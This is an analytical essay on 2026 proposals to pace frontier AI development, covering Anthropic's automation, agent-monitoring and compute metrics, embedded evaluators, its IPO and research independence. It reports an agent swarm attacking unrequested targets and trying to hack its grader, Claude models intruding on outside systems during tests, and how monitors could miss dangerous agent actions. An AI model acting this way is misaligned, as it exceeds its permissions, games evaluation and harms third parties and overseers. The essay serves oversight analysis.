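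Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident during a test of OpenAI's models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

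He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models do show these behaviors, and he believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

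His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
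3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because of antitrust law. The third faces the verification problem that Favaro and Clark described. Embedded evaluators could solve part of that problem, much as the resident inspectors did for missiles, but only at companies that let them in.

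### How others responded

Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, soon joined the call. According to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies had also signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

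In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covered METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That pace is consistent with the company's view that a pause by one lab achieves little, but it also means that Anthropic had not visibly given anything up by calling for a slowdown.

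Some critics had already seen self-interest in the June report. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that investors were putting huge sums into startups focused on self-improving AI. Warning about the technology can therefore help a company raise money for it. Skeptics can also point to Amodei's description of pacing, in which he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement among the leading labs could spare all of them from racing. But a limit on the best models would also let weaker competitors catch up, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic would gain overall.

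In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

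That is hard to reconcile with what Favaro and Clark said in June, when they wanted a temporary pause to be possible and expected Anthropic to join one. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can want a pause to be possible and still oppose one now. Amodei also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But by November he was arguing for slower progress, and the pause had become a last resort.

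### Three measures of what happens inside a lab

A limit on the pace of AI development can only work if someone can measure that pace. The Institute's May agenda asked how to measure it, a question TechRadar highlighted at the time. The Institute gave a partial answer on September 17, five days after Amodei's essay, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the paper, and Clark set the direction of the research.

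Most public tests examine what a finished model can do. These three measures describe how a company makes its models, and Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could use them. The figures and suggested checks below come from 박정환's summary:

| Measure | Anthropic's figures | What an outside check would need |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research AI does | August: Claude led 26% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously | A common method, and tests of the judging model by outsiders or with another company's model |
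| How well people oversee agents | August: monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The share of known bad actions that monitors catch, and an independent red team |
| Where computing power goes | July 13–20: 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety | Published definitions, and a repeat of the classification on a random sample |

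Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing, so they also serve as a starting point for comparison.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic calls the first measure its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates with people. At AL4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

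IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI contribution.

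In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The share at AL4 had risen to 26% from less than 1% in February, and Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) used the figure in its headline. A scale with only a few steps can make gradual progress look sudden. If engineers used to check Claude's work several times during a task and now check it mostly at the end, the task may move from AL3 to AL4. The index rises sharply when many similar tasks move up together.

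The index can mislead in other ways too. Claude may misjudge its own contribution, especially if the written records leave out what people decided in conversation. A percentage of tasks doesn't show how important each task is. If Claude took over hundreds of routine experiments while people kept the few decisions that determine how good a model will be, the index would rise a lot without much change in who directs the research.

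Direction matters because Anthropic worries that in AI-led work, AI will start making consequential decisions, such as which line of research to pursue (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The index would be more useful for a slowdown if Anthropic reported those decisions separately.

### How well people oversee agents

The second measure concerns agents working on Anthropic's own systems. The company's most widely used internal platform alone had about 30,000 agents active at once. Anthropic tracks how many of the agents' actions pass through monitors, how quickly the monitors review them, and how often a problem goes to a higher level of review.

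It monitors agents in two ways. One system checks actions before an agent carries them out, and can block or change them. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and stopped more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. The other system reads records of finished work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for another look, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. That is roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so the review relies on AI to sort the transcripts correctly.

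A low blocking rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. If agents attempt 40,000 dangerous actions in a month and the monitor catches half, it blocks 20,000 and misses 20,000. If they attempt 200,000 and it catches a tenth, it still blocks 20,000 but misses 180,000. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to plant actions it knows to be bad and publish how many the monitor catches.

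Coverage of 100% is somewhat reassuring, since an unmonitored action can't be blocked. But it doesn't show that the monitors work, and it doesn't cover what agents do on other companies' computers, which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident.

### Where the computing power goes

The third measure is how Anthropic divides its computing power, which the company calls one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Chips are expensive physical objects, and cloud providers and electricity companies can see signs of how many a lab is using. Anthropic classified its computing work by purpose for the week of July 13 to 20 and found that safety research received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research.

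That doesn't mean safety received 6% of the effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic explained that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. A single week may also be unusual, because a large training run would lower safety's share even if the safety teams did the same work. Safety research can also gain computing power while its share falls. If Anthropic doubled its total computing power and cut safety's share from 6% to 5%, safety researchers would have two-thirds more than before.

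Safety accounted for 12% of the computing in research led by AI. If both figures use the same definitions, Claude led twice as large a share of the computing in safety research as in AI research overall. This could be good for a slowdown, since AI would be helping safety research keep up. It also makes oversight more important, because a model that sabotaged a safety experiment could make its successors look safer than they were.

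Much work is hard to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more useful to customers, and a company that wanted to look careful could count it as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a stricter system. Each company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data. It would count any job that improved capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if the job also helped safety. An outside auditor would check the totals, which the company could publish every two weeks.

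In their example, a company that isn't pacing spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities research. With pacing, that falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Because the company would still be using its chips, a slowdown would cost it less than it might seem. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly proposes using incentives to move computing power and talent to other goals, such as new applications, once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold.

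Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, because a company could rent computing power elsewhere or mislabel its research. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size is small enough to tell 66% from 20%, but too large to track small changes in a safety share like the one Anthropic reported.

### What other metrics would add

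Before the Institute published its measures, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed a broader set, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert human control. It treats no single metric as sufficient and allows for companies to share some metrics only with governments or auditors.

Spending is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. If a lab's spending on chips keeps rising for each dollar it pays researchers, machines may be taking over the work, although higher chip prices would also raise that ratio. Time records could show whether people still choose experiments or mostly review what AI has done. The index assigns a level to each task, so it could miss a shift in people's time from one task to another.

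The largest gap is in the data on incidents. Anthropic's blocking rate doesn't separate an agent's clumsy mistakes from deliberate attempts to get around a restriction, and ten deliberate attempts would be more alarming than 20,000 mistakes. Anthropic also measures its inputs to safety research but not the results, so its numbers can't show whether safety is lagging behind capabilities, which is the main reason to slow down.

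### A limit based on pretraining loss

None of the Institute's measures comes with a value at which a lab should stop. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves.

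In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, the loss is about 2.30. At one in eight, it falls to 2.08. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, e^loss, which would be 10 in the first case and 8 in the second. Loss also measures compression, because a program needs fewer bits to store text that a model predicts well.

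Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete pacing system would have to make up for them.

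One weakness of a limit on loss is that a lab that had reached it could leave pretraining alone and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Loss doesn't depend on this stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

A common limit would also be hard to set. Loss depends on the test text and how the model divides it into tokens, so two companies' numbers aren't comparable unless the companies agree on both. The test text would have to stay secret, because a model that had already seen it would score too well. Nobody knows in advance which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability. Pachocki's suggestion of combining loss with other measurements would help, and the Institute's automation index is an obvious candidate, since it tracks how close a lab is to recursive self-improvement.

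### Have the evaluators and the promised meetings arrived?

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with desks and equipment at Anthropic. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

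Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require some redactions. In November, METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers often can't judge whether the evaluators are right when most of the best evidence has been removed.

A month before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the audit. He also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

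His last point is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. The law Amodei outlined in November could give evaluators similar protection if Congress passed it. Without such a law, their access depends on Anthropic's goodwill and its wish to avoid the embarrassment of withdrawing it.

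Anthropic also said that evaluators would monitor measures like the Institute's three. None appears to have published a check of them by early December.

There is less evidence of the meetings that Favaro and Clark promised in June. They said that over the following months Anthropic would bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies to discuss recursive self-improvement and coordination, and would publish the results. Outside experts attended a workshop to look for weaknesses in the September measures, but it is unclear who they were or whether Anthropic counts the workshop as one of the promised conversations. Anthropic does not appear to have published an account of what the experts said.

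## Can researchers inside an AI company report on it candidly?

Anthropic's researchers can report on the company candidly up to a point. They have published results that were awkward for it, including some that undercut its most impressive numbers. But Anthropic decides what they may release, and it has withheld much of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up its own development. The stock-market listing in November made unwelcome findings more damaging to the company, and Anthropic has not announced any funding or publication rights that would protect the Institute from that pressure.

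### What insiders can see and do

Working inside the company helps researchers most when they study models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Frontier Red Team could test Claude Mythos Preview while university researchers had no access to it. That testing gave software companies a few months to fix flaws before a similar model was free to download.

Insiders can also use records that few companies would share with outsiders. For example, to test whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project, Anthropic needed records showing when its own researchers had gone wrong. Insiders can change a question that turns out to be misleading and run it again, which the outside groups in Anthropic's August pilot could not do.

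The last advantage is influence, since an employee can object to a product before its release, while an outsider usually learns about it afterwards. There is little public evidence that the Institute has changed a product in this way, but such evidence would be hard to find, because if a researcher persuaded the people training Claude to fix a fault, customers would see only the finished model.

Researchers can sometimes get access without working for the company. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks while METR paid their salaries. They estimated the overall speed-up in Anthropic's progress, a figure that was not in the Institute's June report.

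### How honest research can still mislead

Anthropic pays the Institute's researchers, and many of them presumably own its shares. About half of Anthropic's employees have reduced their personal stake by pledging shares to charity, with the company matching their gifts, according to its announcement of its Public Benefit Fund, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). But even a researcher who gave away every share would depend on Anthropic for a salary and data.

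Choosing which studies to release can mislead the public even if every researcher is honest. Suppose the Institute ran 20 sound studies of whether Claude improves people's test scores, and the true effect was zero. By chance, some would find a small gain and others a small loss. If each had a standard error of two points and Anthropic published only the five with the largest gains, those five would show an average gain of about 2.4 points.

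AI companies also have an unusual incentive, because they can profit from a study that finds their product alarming, while a drug company wants studies to find its product safe. A model that can break into a browser can probably help defend one too, and investors want to own the most powerful technology.

Candor from Anthropic's researchers can be hard to recognize. A warning that AI could put millions of people out of work sounds like an admission against Anthropic's interest, but employers can also take it as a sign that Claude can do a lot of work. A finding that Claude is weak, or that it harms its users, would be better evidence of candor.

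### Awkward findings that Anthropic published

By that standard, the best example is the June report, in which Favaro and Clark warned that the code figures were inflated and showed that Claude rarely improved on researchers' good decisions. Anthropic sells agents, so another good example is the finding that groups of Claude agents often make worse decisions than a single agent.

The economists' results are harder to classify. They reported that companies using Claude were hiring less, and that Anthropic was giving a smaller share of its own technical jobs to juniors. These findings are politically awkward for Anthropic, but a manager who wants to cut costs might see them as a reason to buy Claude.

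Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the models' behavior misaligned, although it could have blamed only the faulty setup that had connected them to the internet. However, Anthropic could not have counted on keeping the incidents secret, because the owners of those systems might have traced the intrusions.

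### Evidence it held back

The August risk report is the clearest case of Anthropic publishing less than it knew. Its public statement that AI was not yet making research twice as fast was literally consistent with the private estimate, but omitted how close the company was to that threshold. METR later published its own estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

The Institute published the share of Anthropic's computing power that went to safety research during one week in July, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of the same subject. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as protecting trade secrets, but the public has no outside check of the figure.

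Anthropic also seems to describe recursive self-improvement differently to different audiences. In June, Favaro and Clark warned that it could lead to people losing control of AI. Mowshowitz finds that achieving it is the core business plan in the document Anthropic filed to sell its shares, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot", along with Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

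Both accounts can be true, since a technology can be profitable and dangerous. But then a measurement that the Institute publishes as a warning, such as the rising share of research that Claude leads, is also good news for investors.

### What happened to OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI also employs economists to study how AI affects work. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. At least one other team member left in the same period.

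Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic downsides, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces scrutiny over economic research as departures highlight publishing limits*. In a memo after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems. The company said its economic research had expanded under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and was still rigorous.

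Kwon's argument reasonably describes what a company should do, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI could work on a solution and also publish the study of the problem.

OpenAI's economists report to its chief global affairs officer, whose job includes relations with governments. Anthropic's economists report to Clark, while Sarah Heck runs the policy team. Anthropic's arrangement is better because the person responsible for persuading lawmakers doesn't also supervise the research. Its economists have also published the kind of finding OpenAI reportedly became reluctant to release, such as the decline in hiring.

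However, outsiders don't know what either company has shelved. The complaints about OpenAI became public only because people left or talked to a reporter. None of the Institute's economists appears to have made a similar complaint, but the Institute is only nine months old, and outsiders can't tell whether they are content or afraid to speak.

In a more serious dispute in the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. It said on October 9 that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". The researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). They also said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach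 of trust"*, 2026).

Public accounts don't settle who was right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and some leaks could help attackers or competitors. But the case shows that outside evaluators, such as the METR team now at Anthropic, still depend on employees. An evaluator who doesn't know a test exists can't ask for its results. If employees can lose their jobs for pointing out too much, the evaluator sees mainly what managers want to show.

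Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but the state keeps those reports confidential.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic completed its stock-market listing on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock.

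Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly to pay for this, so a study that reduced sales would hurt the company more than it would if the commitments were smaller.

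Kahn expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. The pressure will come mainly through the share price, because outside investors have few votes. The founders' single share carries more votes than all the public's shares combined, and the seven technology companies received shares with no general vote. Investors who disliked the Institute could sell, but they couldn't force Anthropic to close it.

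Clark, who heads the Institute, is one of Anthropic's founders and helps control the company that his researchers study. This protects the Institute as long as he supports it, but makes it even less independent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which means it may skip some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

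The listing clearly benefits candor by giving Anthropic a strong reason to check the numbers the Institute publishes. US law lets investors sue a company whose false or misleading statements cost them money, and Anthropic now has a great many investors. But the law doesn't generally require a company to publish every finding, and a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague sentence to a precise one. In its early November filing, Anthropic was similarly guarded about whether its progress had doubled.

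### Who controls the Public Benefit Fund?

Anthropic's board controls the Fund. The company gave it 846,840,960 shares, equal to 5% of all shares as of June 30, counting stock options and similar rights. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. Until the board approves a governance structure, it will decide how to distribute the money, according to passages of Anthropic's filing quoted by Token Runner, a website built with Claude.

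The Long-Term Benefit Trust has some indirect influence through the directors it elects, who in early October were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, according to loops. But the trustees don't manage the Fund themselves, and its shares carry no general vote.

The terms are still unclear. Anthropic said on October 18 that the contribution needed stockholders' approval. Eight days later, it wrote in the filing that it had already contributed the shares, and Token Runner found no mention of a vote. Anthropic promised to publish more about the Fund's governance in the following months.

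The board can make the first of its optional 2% additions only if the shares close above $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 trading days. They closed at $88.91 on November 20. Because this rule makes the Fund richer when Anthropic does well, the people who run the Fund have another reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

Anthropic has not announced any link between the Fund and the Institute, though they share a subject. In *Investing in the public benefit*, Anthropic gives job losses from AI as an example of a problem that may need bolder action, and suggests that the Fund could pay particular groups of people directly. The Institute's economists could help decide which groups, but Anthropic hasn't said they will.

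The Fund could make the Institute more independent if the board wanted it to. About $700 million, or 1% of the Fund, would pay for 60 researchers for more than 11 years at $1 million each per year. The Institute would have to sell the shares, or its budget would still depend on how well Anthropic does. It would also need a contract guaranteeing access to unreleased models and usage data, because an endowment alone would leave it with less information than it has now.

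### Marketing and sincere belief

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, is among the mildest critics. He saw "a bit of navel-gazing" in the June report, as well as marketing and sincere belief, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Others had reasons to suspect hype. Anthropic published the report about a week after confidentially filing to sell shares, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety to pursue a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning rules that hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

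The timing doesn't show that the report was wrong. In its May agenda, the Institute had promised more detail about Anthropic's own work, and METR's later assessment supported the main finding that progress had sped up. Mollick's point about sincerity is harder to answer. People who join Anthropic tend to believe that powerful AI is coming soon, and they may accept evidence for it too easily even without pressure from managers. A right to publish can't correct a shared belief, so outsiders with different assumptions need to be able to examine the same data.

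### Whose interests do the trustees represent?

*Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, criticizes two of the Trust's four members, Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine. It calls Bernanke the architect of the Wall Street bailouts. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, and directs the North American group of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for officials, executives and academics. Jacobin argues that Anthropic's choice of trustees shows what the company thinks the interests of humanity are.

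Anthropic gives a different reason for choosing Bernanke. When he joined, Daniela Amodei said his career had run from studying how economies react to disruption to helping steer the world's largest economy through it. That experience is relevant if AI disrupts the economy. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic also refused two military uses of Claude and lost government business as a result, which makes it hard to believe that the security establishment simply controls the company.

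Jacobin's argument is mostly about shared assumptions, though, and one refusal doesn't answer it. Trustees can overlook a question that people in their profession rarely ask, even if nobody tells them to. This affects the Institute because the Trust helped write its research agenda, and Anthropic expects the Institute's findings to inform the trustees. A trustee who had represented workers or campaigned against surveillance might ask for different studies.

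### Should safety-minded researchers leave?

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that public attention to the danger surged. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but judged current models low-risk.

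Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger is serious. Hubinger's estimate shows that at least some senior staff can state alarming views publicly without resigning first. But Coxon's accusation concerned the company's own conduct, which people can usually criticize more freely after they leave. The resignation also attracted attention that another technical report might not have.

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One reason to leave is that a company benefits from the skill and reputation of respected researchers even if they disagree with its decisions. This objection can be made against the Institute's staff, because their work helps improve Claude and makes Anthropic look responsible.

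The Institute's staff have less reason to leave Anthropic than the people who train frontier models do. If they all left, Anthropic could keep building models at nearly the same speed, but the public would learn less about those models and the staff could no longer object from inside the company. Staying is useful only if they can publish what they find and are prepared to resign if they can't. Korinek and Jones have university jobs to return to, and Hitzig has already resigned from one AI company on principle.

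### Which safeguards would help?

Different objections call for different safeguards:

| Objection | Safeguard | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can block or delay a study | A written right to publish, with limited grounds for review and a deadline | Terms like these for outside groups in the pilot, but no published rule for staff |
| Anthropic releases only the results it likes | A public register of each study before it begins, with an expected end date | A list of questions without dates |
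| The measurements may be wrong | Replication by outsiders who can see the underlying records | METR's access, with redactions, and published totals from the pilot |
| Researchers may lose their jobs for speaking | Legal protection and a confidential route to an outside body | SB 53, which protects some staff who report catastrophic risks |
| The Institute depends on Anthropic's money | An endowment that the company can't withdraw | None |

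A right to publish is the most direct answer to Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI. It would need exceptions, since nobody should publish instructions for exploiting an unpatched software flaw. The company could send disputed cases to an outside reviewer, who would check whether the material was dangerous or confidential, or merely embarrassing.

If Anthropic listed 20 studies in a public register in advance and then published five, outsiders would know that 15 were missing and could ask why. Each entry would need only the study's question, a outline of its method and the date, so Anthropic would not have to reveal any trade secrets.

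SB 53 is too narrow to protect most of the Institute's work. It protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about severe dangers, but it probably wouldn't protect an economist who released a suppressed study of job losses.

Anthropic's promises are also easier to withdraw than a contract or a law. Nolan noted that in February the company dropped a central commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued. Anthropic could use a similar argument to withhold a damaging study if its rivals published nothing comparable. A publication rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove that excuse.

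None of these safeguards would satisfy Coxon or Bengio, because better reporting doesn't make it responsible to build a dangerous technology. They would address only whether the public can believe what the Institute publishes. The simplest first step would be to let the Institute's own researchers publish unflattering results, as Anthropic's contracts already allowed the outside groups in its pilot to do.
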